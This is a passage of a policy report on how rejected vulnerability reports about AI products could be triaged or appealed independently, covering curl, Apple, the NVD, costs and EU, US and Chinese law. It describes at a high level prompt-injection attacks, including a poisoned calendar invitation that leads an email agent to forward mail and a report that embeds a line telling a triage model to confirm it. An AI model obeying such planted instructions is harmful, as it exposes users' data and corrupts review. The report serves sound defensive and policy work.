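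Neither track fits cases where the vendor accepts a report and then tells nobody, as happened with Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review. In such cases, the finder only needs a ruling on who must be told. Escalation could begin if, within a fixed number of days of confirming the flaw, the vendor has neither published an advisory nor explained why customers don't need to act. Because the vendor has already confirmed the flaw, the coordinator would not have to reproduce it and could decide from the correspondence whether users needed a warning.

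## What would independent triage cost, and what could go wrong?

The proposed timetable gives a coordinator 14 days to test a rejected report and write an opinion. Two analysts could do that for a few disputes a month but not for hundreds. AI has made reports very easy to write, and AI companies publish little about how many they receive. The fullest public record of the problem comes from curl, the data-transfer project.

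### From worthless reports to too many good ones

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, has counted its vulnerability reports for years. An early tally in his *curl bug-bounty stats* came to about six a month. By May 2026, he wrote in *The pressure*, curl was getting more than one a day.

Many of the additional reports in 2025 were worthless. The share that described a real vulnerability fell from about 15% to below 5%, partly because people were submitting whatever a chatbot had told them. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one report that cited a dangerous function that does not exist and a crash that never happens. On 31 January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, after spending more than $100,000 on 87 real vulnerabilities. Bounties probably don't fully explain the growth, since HackerOne's figures showed that Ruby, Node and Rails also paid them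 and had seen little or no increase in reports.

From March the invented reports almost disappeared, but the volume kept rising. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the confirmed share back at 15–16%, with AI involved in almost every report. The reports helped curl's users but exhausted its maintainers, because a plausible report takes longer to judge than an obvious fake. According to the slides, assessing each one takes hours or days, while fixing the problem is usually quick. Stenberg also quotes an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reviewing them cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

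In July 2026, curl took a month off from vulnerability reports. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes a warning that curl, as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), had to respond within 72 hours about some critical flaws. He replied that curl's Root, the organization that oversees it as a CNA, could assign any urgent identifiers, and none were needed. The break shows a weakness in escalating reports when a vendor doesn't respond. Had the proposed timetable applied to curl, a coordinator would have started taking over its reports in mid-July, along with those of other projects that had copied the idea, even though nobody was hiding anything. A large AI company has less excuse for a month of silence because it can hire more analysts, but a small one might not be able to.

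Overload can also change what a vendor counts as a vulnerability. In the autumn posts collected with *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says curl has raised its bar for low-severity flaws, and he intends to refuse more reports about strange combinations of settings that nobody would use. These refusals may well be right, but they show that a vendor can become stricter from exhaustion, without any wish to avoid embarrassment. The possibility of an appeal can restrain an overworked vendor. The project considered dismissing all low-severity flaws, but decided it couldn't because the CVE Program has an appeals process and somebody else would assign the identifiers.

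Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Anyone can comment on the verdict, and the maintainers will reconsider if the argument is convincing. This is probably about the cheapest outside review possible. Stenberg accepts that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, and keeps high and critical reports private. An AI company could also take reports of hallucinations in public, but not the report of the poisoned invitation, because attackers could copy it. Volunteers also couldn't test the version of the agent the finder used.

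### Limits at Apple and at the NVD

In June 2026 Apple capped the number of security reports a researcher could have open. Anyone who reached the cap had to wait 30 days or request a larger quota. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) describes the effect on Bynario, a seven-person security company that had reported eight flaws to Apple the year before. Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in three weeks, but ran into the cap when it tried to report five of them. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* instead describes Bynario as being blocked after it had submitted the five. In both accounts, the cap delayed a report of a way to take full control of a Mac.

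Apple contacted Bynario after the *Financial Times* took up the story and has since received the details, according to Bitdefender. Bynario's own chief executive estimated the often-repeated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Apple says researchers can easily get a higher limit on reports, but a per-person cap still stops researchers who find many flaws sooner than those who find few, regardless of the quality of their reports.

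An outside body would need its own limit on submissions. It could set quotas based on each finder's record, much as GitHub's bounty program now separates verified researchers from everyone else. It could also charge a fee, though Stenberg rejected that for curl because handling international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

Until April 2026, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs, came close to triaging every published vulnerability independently. It aimed to add a list of affected products and its own severity score to every CVE, even if the CNA had already supplied a score. When the CNA was the vendor, customers also got a score from an organization that wasn't selling the product.

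CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Its staff processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that dated from early 2024. NIST now gives priority to flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software, according to The Hacker News (2026). It no longer routinely adds its own score when the CNA has provided one, but anyone can request one from NIST by email.

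NIST has in effect moved from independent triage of every report (rule C) to escalation (rule B). Its task was also easier than that of a reviewer of AI platform vulnerabilities, because it worked from published records and did not have to decide whether a secret attack on somebody else's servers had succeeded.

### Can outsiders help with the bottleneck?

Filippo Valsorda used to lead the security team for Google's Go programming language, where he taught new members that a vulnerability report was a favour. The finder supplied knowledge of the flaw and silence while the team fixed it, both of which were scarce. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that neither is scarce now that maintainers and attackers can run models that find the same flaws. The bottleneck is deciding which findings are real. He thinks outsiders can't meaningfully help with that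 unless the maintainers already trust them, because sorting strangers' emails is about as much work as sorting a model's output.

The argument is strongest for open-source code, which anyone can scan. Outsiders can't scan the email agent's code, and the vendor can't learn from the code alone how often a poisoned invitation works. A finder who sends fifty invitations and records the results has already done part of the triage. Valsorda's point about trust is a good reason to send appeals to an established body such as CERT/CC instead of assembling a new panel for each dispute. But he is writing about maintainers who want to know which reports are right. If the vendor hired more analysts, customers would have no more reason to believe it, because it would still have a stake in the answer.

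Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, puts more faith in cooperation. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that a process based on people and trust is still needed despite the speed of AI. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case, adding that specialists are still needed to validate findings, judge their real impact, write reliable fixes and advise the people who run the software.

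Red Hat's experience with a Linux flaw called Copy Fail supports this only in part. Linux kernel developers published a CVE for it on 22 April 2026, in a batch of 100, and few people could have told from the description that the flaw was serious. A week later a security company published an attack that let any logged-in user take over the machine. Red Hat learned of the attack on the same day as the public, raised its severity rating immediately and released its first fixes five days later. The finders had told the kernel's developers but not the companies that distribute Linux, and a coordinator might have corrected that. But the CVE had been public for a week, and Red Hat's specialists had apparently not recognised its importance either. Red Hat describes these events in a post that advertises a paid advisory service.

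### Could AI do the triage?

AI companies and coordinators could also use models to judge reports. Apple and others already use AI to sort them, though TechSpot notes that verifying a report still takes people far longer than generating one. Three AI-assisted searches of curl's code show what models might get right and wrong when judging reports.

| Search | What it reported | What curl accepted as vulnerabilities |
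|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos model, May 2026 | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 |
| An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably with OpenAI's models, June 2026 | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 at the time of writing |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 |

The blogger mjtsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes Stenberg, who was amused by the word "confirmed" in the Mythos report. Three of the report's other four findings described limitations that curl had already documented, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The June figures come from Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026).

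The 45 OSS Scanner findings are the most useful, because Stenberg gives the outcome of each. Curl classed five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a real problem, but curl agreed that only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. Most of the disputes between finders and AI companies are about whether a problem is a vulnerability, and Stenberg adds that human reporters are bad at judging this too.

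But curl's maintainers were judging their own code, by a standard they had just raised, and a neutral reviewer might have accepted more than five. The outside firms that Anthropic pays had confirmed 94.2% of Claude's findings in open-source projects. Those were different findings, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the confirmation rate depends heavily on who reviews the findings and what standard they apply. The scanner also found the most serious curl vulnerability since 2023 in September, and the maintainers confirmed it within hours.

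A reviewer could reasonably use a model to replay an attack fifty times, look for duplicates and shorten long reports, then let a person decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability. Automating more than that carries a particular danger for AI products. A report about the poisoned invitation includes the invitation itself, and a dishonest finder could add a line telling the triage model to confirm the report. If the reviewer used the vendor's own model, that model might also share the weakness it was supposed to judge.

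### How many reviewers?

Suppose AI vendors together receive 1,000 reports a month, and each report takes three hours to judge. A full-time reviewer works about 160 hours a month, so independent triage of every report would take 3,000 hours, or about 19 reviewers. If the vendors instead judged the reports first and rejected 950, and finders appealed a tenth of those rejections, the outside body would have to judge 95 cases. That would take 285 hours, or about two reviewers.

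These inputs are illustrative. The next table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Assumption | Reviewers for every report | Reviewers for appeals only |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 19 | 2 |
| Every report takes eight hours | 50 | 5 |
| Half of the rejected finders appeal | 19 | 9 |
| The 95 disputed cases take 20 hours each | 29 | 12 |
| Five times as many reports | 94 | 9 |

Escalation needs fewer people in every row, but the advantage shrinks if appeals are common or difficult, and they are likely to be both. A finder can have a chatbot write an appeal in a minute, so the appeal rate could easily exceed a tenth unless the reviewer requires a working demonstration. Easy cases also tend to settle before anyone appeals, which leaves the reviewer with harder disputes like the one over MCP. The last row is also plausible, since curl's reports rose four- to fivefold between 2024 and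 May 2026.

At about $72 an hour, the rate implied by Contrast Security's example, the first row comes to $2.6 million a year to triage every report and about $250,000 a year to triage only appeals. These figures exclude managers, lawyers, secure computers and the cost of running the AI products under test. Even if those doubled the total, the appeals service would cost about $500,000 a year, roughly three times OpenAI's current top bounty of $172,000.

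### Wrong verdicts

An outside reviewer without the vendor's logs will sometimes overrule a vendor that was right. How often this happens depends on which reports reach the reviewer. Continuing the example, suppose 30 of the 950 rejected reports are valid, and the reviewer recognises 90% of valid reports but also confirms 5% of invalid ones.

If the reviewer examined all 950, it would confirm 27 valid reports and mistakenly confirm 46 invalid ones, so nearly two-thirds of its reversals would be wrong. The reviewer could instead examine only reports whose finders appeal. People with a real attack are more likely to persist, so 20 of 95 appeals might be valid. The reviewer would then confirm 18 valid reports and about four invalid ones. A much larger share of its reversals would be correct, but 12 valid reports would stay rejected, compared with three if it examined all 950.

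Access to logs and to the tested version would reduce both kinds of error. If a vendor refused access, the reviewer could publish that fact and limit its verdict to what it had observed. The reviewer also needs to be able to answer "undetermined", since a reviewer who must choose between yes and no will guess. It should generally leave designing the fix to the vendor, because someone who knew curl less well than its maintainers might have recommended the scanner's backwards patch.

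### Leaks and stolen reports

Every organisation that learns about a flaw before it is fixed can leak it. Microsoft gives members of its Active Protections Program, mostly security companies, early details of flaws so that they can prepare defences. In July 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, about a day before the first patches came out. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the attackers had learned of the flaws through a leak from the programme. The timing was suspicious but did not prove a leak, because a researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May and others might have worked it out. Microsoft later stopped sending sample attack code to members in some countries, including China, where companies must report flaws to the government.

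The problem is older than the SharePoint case. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (jericho, 2026) argues that people will keep breaking embargoes. In spring 2026, somebody leaked details of Dirty Frag, another Linux flaw, and its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, had to publish before anyone had a patch. Red Hat publishes immediately when an embargo breaks so that customers at least know about the risk. More cases will probably involve many parties, according to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), because AI-assisted finders are auditing the same shared code.

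An appeals body adds less to this risk than an early-warning programme does. It can limit a case to two or three reviewers, whereas Microsoft's programme has to reach many companies to be useful. It also hears mostly about flaws that the vendor has rejected or ignored, so no repair is on the way. A leak does little harm if the vendor was right, and although it is dangerous if the vendor was wrong, so is leaving the flaw unrepaired. The same reasoning does not justify independent triage of every report, which would also mean sharing flaws that vendors were about to repair.

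A body that triaged every report would hold a database of unrepaired flaws in every major AI product, which would attract criminals and foreign intelligence services. If it heard only appeals, it would hold far fewer flaws, and could delete its working files after publication and keep only hashes. It would also have to choose its tools carefully, because Stenberg found that GitHub's private reporting system emailed the whole report to curl's team and offered no way to turn that off.

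AI products add a privacy problem, because logs that show whether the email agent obeyed instructions in an invitation may also contain customers' mail. Reviewers should therefore examine these logs on the vendor's premises or systems and take away only counts and short extracts.

### Who would pay, and who might sue?

Governments fund much of the existing system, and that funding can be unreliable. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its US government contract to run the CVE program would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months. A funding lapse during a dispute would leave the finder waiting and the vendor's rejection in force. Any rule that relies on a coordinator should therefore keep the publication date in place if the coordinator closes or misses its deadline. Several governments could also share the cost, so no single budget decision could stop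 the work.

Users are unlikely to pay voluntarily. During curl's July holiday, its maintainers promised to keep supporting paying customers, which might have persuaded worried companies to sign up. No company did, although curl runs on billions of devices. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried.

That leaves the vendors to fund the reviewer. They have the money, but also an interest in the verdicts. If they could stop paying after an unwelcome decision, the reviewer would have a reason to favor them, as do the bounty platforms that some of Akgul's interviewees distrusted. If they paid a fee only when they lost, the reviewer would profit from overruling them. A fixed annual levy on every large vendor, payable whatever the results, would avoid both incentives. Government money carries a different risk, because an intelligence agency might prefer that a useful flaw stay secret.

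The reviewers' careers are harder to separate from the vendors. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI, six other firms have reviewed findings for Anthropic, and anyone good enough to judge a disputed prompt injection could probably get a job at either company. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave nobody qualified. The CVE system already allows some overlap, since Red Hat helps settle disputes as a CNA of last resort while selling software that receives CVEs. A workable rule might bar reviewers from cases involving a recent client, a current employer or a company they are discussing a job with.

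Lawsuits could be a more immediate threat to a small team. A vendor might sue over a verdict that cost it sales, and a customer might sue after relying on one that cleared the agent. The reviewer can protect itself somewhat by reporting measurements. "The April version forwarded mail in 15 of 50 attempts" is easier to defend than "the agent is insecure", and more useful to a customer. Vendors could also extend their safe-harbour promises, which now mostly cover finders, to coordinators.

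It is hard to prove from a single verdict that funders have captured the triage body, because an honest reviewer will sometimes side with a company that pays it. The body could publish how many appeals it received about each vendor, how many it upheld and how long each took, and invite a second body to review a random sample of cases again. If the two disagreed mainly in cases involving the largest contributors, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that funding had influenced the verdicts.

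## What do existing laws require?

An outside reviewer needs access to the vendor's records, protection from lawsuits and some way to ensure its verdict has consequences. A legislature could provide all three, and governments in Europe, the United States and China already regulate parts of vulnerability reporting. But most of their laws apply only after an attack or an injury and leave the vendor to decide whether a finder's report is right.

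Suppose the finder reports the poisoned invitation on 1 December 2026, the vendor rejects the report, and no criminal has used the attack yet. Of the six reporting duties below, only China's could apply, and only if the vendor accepted that its product had a vulnerability.

| Law | Who must report what | To whom | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers: vulnerabilities under attack, and severe security incidents | A national response team and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
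| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Model providers: serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System providers: serious incidents | National authorities or the AI Office | Usually 15 days, with 2 or 10 for the gravest cases | Waits for the high-risk rules, in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers: critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
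| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier AI developers: safety incidents | A new state office | 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rule | Vendors: any vulnerability in their products | The industry ministry | Two days | Applies since 1 September 2021 |

### Flaws under attack: the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software on the EU market. Its reporting duty began more than a year before its main product rules take effect, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. The duty to maintain a disclosure policy is one of those later rules and starts in December 2027, although the 2026 guide by CISA and its partners describes it as a current requirement.

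A manufacturer files one report through ENISA's platform, and it goes to a national response team and ENISA at the same time. If the email company learned at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals were using the invitation, it would have to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. The form has a field for the date of a "corrective or mitigating measure", so a partial repair finished on day 21 would probably make the final report due by day 35.

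The vendor makes the first judgement at each step. The duty depends on "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability, and the vendor usually holds that evidence. The vendor also rates the severity, and can wait until the final report to do so. *Vulnerability Coordination*, a 2024 study of the Act, compares this trigger with the American idea of a known exploited vulnerability. In the United States, CISA decides which vulnerabilities go on its list of known exploited ones, so a vendor cannot keep one off by doubting the evidence.

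Most of the published cases would have fallen outside the Act even if it had applied at the time, because nobody documented a real theft through Guan's attack or EchoLeak. A company that has rejected a report also has little reason to search its logs for attacks it does not believe in, so it may never find the evidence that starts the Act's deadline.

The Act doesn't clearly cover all hosted AI services. It covers a product and the remote processing the product needs to work, so if an email agent has an app for customers' phones, the Act probably covers its servers too. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. Claude Code is much more clearly covered because it runs on the customer's own machine.

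The Act also lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability, whether or not it has been used in an attack, and ENISA planned to add that function to the platform after the September launch. If an outsider reports a flaw that criminals are using, the response team has to tell the manufacturer without undue delay. The manufacturer would then find it hard to argue that it did not know. If the finder has no evidence of an attack, the report still creates a useful dated record held by the government, but the manufacturer does not have to report the flaw to anyone.

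### Mediation under the NIS2 Directive

The NIS2 Directive of 2022 comes closer to addressing cases where the vendor has ignored or rejected a finder's report. Article 12 requires every EU country to name one of its response teams as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. Either the finder or the vendor can ask the coordinator to step in. It finds and contacts the companies concerned, helps the finder, negotiates the disclosure timetable and manages cases that involve several vendors. It must also let finders report anonymously. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the article covers services as well as products, so it includes chatbots available only through a website.

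If the finder took the poisoned invitation to such a team, the team could get her evidence to a senior engineer who had never seen it. That might be enough to change the vendor's answer, as GitHub changed its mind when it looked again at Guan's attack. But the engineer might reply that the agent is meant to act on the mail it reads. Article 12 gives the team no power to demand the tested version of the agent or its logs, to rule that the vendor is wrong, or to order a repair. The team can propose publication dates, but the vendor can refuse all of them. This kind of mediation can help clear up a misunderstanding, but the vendor's original answer stands if the two sides understand each other and still disagree.

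Response teams have some firmer powers from other sources. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an attack must inform the affected users, and if it fails to do so in time, the response team may inform them. This takes away the vendor's decision about who must be told, but only for flaws under attack. A team that is also a CNA can sometimes assign a CVE. ENISA also lists market surveillance authorities among the recipients of reports. These national bodies enforce product rules and can investigate products and demand corrections.

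Of the bodies in European law, those authorities come closest to being a binding judge of an AI product's security. Once the product rules apply in December 2027, a vendor that wrongly dismisses a report may also be breaking its legal duty to handle vulnerabilities, and an authority could order it to act. But the authorities enforce the Act across every connected product, from toys to firewalls. The Act gives a finder no right to have an authority hear her case and sets no deadline for the authority to answer. A country could close much of this gap by having its response team refer unresolved disputes to the authority, along with the team's own test results.

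### Incident duties for AI developers

The EU's AI Act imposes two incident-reporting duties, and the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable for one of them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so Article 73 will cover little before December 2027. The email agent would probably not be high-risk even then.

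The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review. Providers of models classified as a systemic risk under the Act must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

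The Act defines a serious incident as a death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A mass theft of private mail might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but an attack that a researcher demonstrated on her own mailbox would not.

The AI Office is still a possible candidate for outside review. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus gives it sole supervision of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Most of the products in the disputes over prompt injection fit that description. The Act also lets the Commission, through the Office, demand access to a general-purpose model and test it, which no coordinator has the power to do. But this power is meant for checking compliance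 and investigating systemic risks, and finders have no procedure for appealing a rejected report to the Office.

California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold. It defines a critical safety incident as harm from a catastrophic risk; a loss of control over a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights, that injures or kills someone; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the law limits which kinds of conduct count. If the poisoned invitation opened 4,000 mailboxes, the thefts would have to cost an average of more than $250,000 each to exceed $1 billion.

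SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional, so a finder cannot insist on an answer. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual summaries the office will publish from 2027 will be anonymised, so customers comparing two email agents will learn nothing from them about either company.

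New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The act places the office that receives reports in the state's Department of Financial Services, whose long experience supervising banks and insurers could be useful if the state ever wanted the office to examine vendors' decisions. For now, as in California, the developer decides whether it has reason to believe an incident occurred.

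### Federal policy in the United States

American federal law has no general requirement that AI companies accept vulnerability reports, but it does require federal civilian agencies to accept them. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, issued in 2020, requires each agency to publish a disclosure policy and promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. The next year CISA (2021) opened a shared platform that receives reports about agencies' websites, triages them and routes them to the agency responsible. The platform provides outside triage on a fairly large scale, at least for the first screening. However, an agency has much less to lose than a company from accepting a report, and CISA is part of the same government, so the platform is weak evidence of how vendors would respond to outside triage.

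The directive rarely covers the AI products that agencies buy. For example, the disclosure policy for get.gov, the service that registers .gov addresses, excludes flaws in vendors' systems and directs finders to report them to the vendor. If a vendor rejects a report that its email agent follows instructions in strangers' invitations, a finder who then reports the flaw to an agency that uses the agent may well be sent back to the vendor.

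CISA has recently made an agency's duty to repair a flaw less dependent on whether the flaw has a CVE. According to Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a directive from August states that the CVE catalogue is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities and requires agencies to fix those missing from it as well. If an AI company refuses an identifier for a flaw, an agency that learns of the flaw some other way must now still fix it.

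The July 2026 guide from CISA, the NSA and their foreign partners is only advisory for private vendors. Some of its advice would put finders in a stronger position if vendors followed it. CISA and its partners recommend that vendors publish time frames for repair and disclosure, warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, and want vendors to check that any outside programme they hire does not silence finders. But a vendor that ignores its own time frame faces no penalty under the guide.

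CISA also coordinates individual cases. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that the agency makes its own initial analysis of a report. It has long reserved the right to publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact an unresponsive vendor. Most European mediators can do less under NIS2. But the 45-day policy doesn't cover a vendor that replies by rejecting the report.

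The newest federal body has the most ambitious mandate. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. It was to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, validate the findings, and prioritize repairs, all in voluntary collaboration with industry. The White House (2026) announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle.

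Validation by a government clearinghouse would be triage independent of the vendor. Gold Eagle supports the first stage of this triage. ExecutiveGov reports that it helps CISA take in reports, validate them and remove duplicates. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that it works inside VINCE, the case system that CISA has shared with CERT/CC, and supplements existing disclosure programmes instead of replacing them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that it coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. A vendor could therefore ignore a Gold Eagle assessment that the poisoned invitation is a real flaw.

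It might never get that opinion, because the clearinghouse exists mainly to handle the many flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. The order refers to software vulnerabilities, which excludes most jailbreaks. Part of the clearinghouse's job is to pick out the findings that need immediate action, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A contested report about one company's agent, with no known victims, would reasonably rank low among them.

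In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive called the government's promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. Luta Security objects in *Gold Eagle* that the government and most private organisations still lack basic processes for handling the reports they already get. Luta sells help with those processes, but its objection fits what happened at curl and the NVD.

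Finders will also have to change how they report to CISA, which scheduled a new system, VINCE-NT, for September 2026. After 17 November, all reports to CISA must go through VINCE-NT, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*. CERT/CC is keeping the old portal, so anyone who reports to CERT/CC, directly or through the reporting tool FLARE-AI, should not assume that CISA will act on the report.

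### What governments might do with the reports

A company that reports an unrepaired flaw to a government is trusting that government not to use it. China's 2021 rule is the usual example of this risk. It requires vendors to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a vulnerability within two days of learning of it, even if no one has exploited it. The rule also forbids people to publish details before the flaw is repaired unless the authorities agree, to exaggerate a flaw's danger, or to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor.

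The ministry has shown that it expects early notice of vulnerabilities. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4Shell flaw to the American foundation that maintains the affected software, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The ministry suspended a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

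There is decent evidence that Chinese intelligence can see such reports, but weaker evidence of what it does with them. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, documented how the ministry's system shares reports with other bodies, including one run by the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using previously unknown flaws more often, and considered the rule a likely reason. The timing fits, but the hackers could have found or bought those flaws elsewhere, and no one has publicly traced a particular flaw from a vendor's compulsory report to an attack. Still, the access alone is enough reason for a foreign vendor to worry.

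In October 2023, about fifty security experts made a similar objection to the draft Cyber Resilience Act in an open letter. They argued that dozens of government agencies would soon hold a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. They also warned that vendors might discourage outside research if every discovery could trigger a report. The experts asked the EU to ban agencies from using the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes, and to delay the reporting duty until 72 hours after a patch was available.

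The EU kept the 24-hour limit in the final text but addressed part of the objection. A flaw that only a good-faith researcher has exploited does not trigger the duty to report. For the early warning due in the first 24 hours, the fields that ENISA marks as compulsory are little more than the names of the manufacturer and product, a title and the type of notification. A general description of the flaw and the exploit follows at 72 hours, and the full description comes only with the final report, after a repair or mitigation exists.

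A regulation that the European Union (2026) published in April also lets the national team withhold a sensitive report from other countries, but only for as long as is strictly necessary. The team can do this, for example, while it waits for a mitigation expected within 72 hours. If none arrives in that time, the team must pass the report on. In rarer cases the manufacturer can mark its notification so that even ENISA sees only part of it at first.

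These limits address concerns about a detailed shared database better than concerns that the first government to read a report will misuse it. That government still learns roughly how the exploit works, perhaps weeks before customers have a repair, and Article 14, which creates the reporting duty, does not forbid it to use the knowledge. But the duty covers only flaws that at least one criminal already knows, so secrecy has partly failed and a warning can protect other potential victims. China's rule lacks this justification because it covers flaws that nobody has attacked.

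An appeals system would resemble China's rule in one respect, because the finder of the poisoned invitation would be giving a government-backed body a working attack that no criminal was yet using. The important differences are that she would do so by choice and could pick another coordinator if she distrusted her own government. Still, a state that wanted finders to escalate would do well to adopt the ban that the open letter asked for and keep the team that hears disputes separate from its intelligence services.

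In Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026), a lawyer warns that banks reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that clearer protections would make companies more willing to share, particularly when a flaw has no fix yet. The same legal risk would give an AI vendor a reason to withhold its logs from an outside reviewer.

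### Legal protection for the finder

A finder who escalates a rejected report has to describe in writing, to a stranger, exactly how she got the system to misbehave. If the vendor considers her testing unauthorised, that description is evidence against her. A right to escalate is therefore worth little to a finder who cannot afford a court case over whether her research was lawful.

The risk depends on what she did. Sending a poisoned invitation to her own mailbox is fairly safe under hacking laws, though it may breach the vendor's terms of use. Testing whether the agent would also reveal another customer's mail is much riskier. Guan examined code inside a program that GitHub had published. Such research can raise questions under Section 1201 of US copyright law, which restricts bypassing technical locks.

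US protections for such work are partial. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. Trump's June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, with no stated exception for research. The order covers only illegal access, so authorised testers should be safe, but vendors and researchers whose findings are unwelcome will disagree about whether the testing was authorised.

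Section 1201 has an exemption for security research, which the government has to renew every three years. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a further exemption for researchers who test generative AI for bias and harmful output, largely because the obstacles they described came from companies' control over accounts and not from Section 1201. No exemption from copyright law can solve that problem. The vendor of a hosted service can close a finder's account without suing her, and she can then no longer repeat the attack for a coordinator.

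Companies' own safe-harbour promises fill some of the gap. In the model wording from CISA and its partners, the vendor says it "will consider your research to be authorized" and will tell others so if a third party sues the finder. But this covers only research that follows the vendor's policy, so a finder who escalates could still be unprotected under confidentiality terms like Anthropic's. Vendors could fix this by adding a sentence stating that a confidential report to a recognised coordinator never breaches the policy. The promise should also cover the finder's account.

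Belgium has gone further. Since 2023, its law has given people who look for flaws without the owner's permission a defence against prosecution if they act without bad intent, do no more than is necessary to demonstrate the flaw, and promptly notify both the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. They therefore don't depend on the vendor's goodwill, and an outside body is told about the flaw from the start. But they may not publish without the centre's consent. This moves control over publication from the vendor to the state, which is an improvement only if the centre answers quickly and has no reason of its own to keep the flaw secret.

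American states have so far left security researchers out of their AI laws. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills from seven states. Four of the bills are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io campaigns for safe harbour and so was looking for threats to research, but it found that none of the bills regulates researchers or creates an offence they could commit. None gives them safe harbour either.

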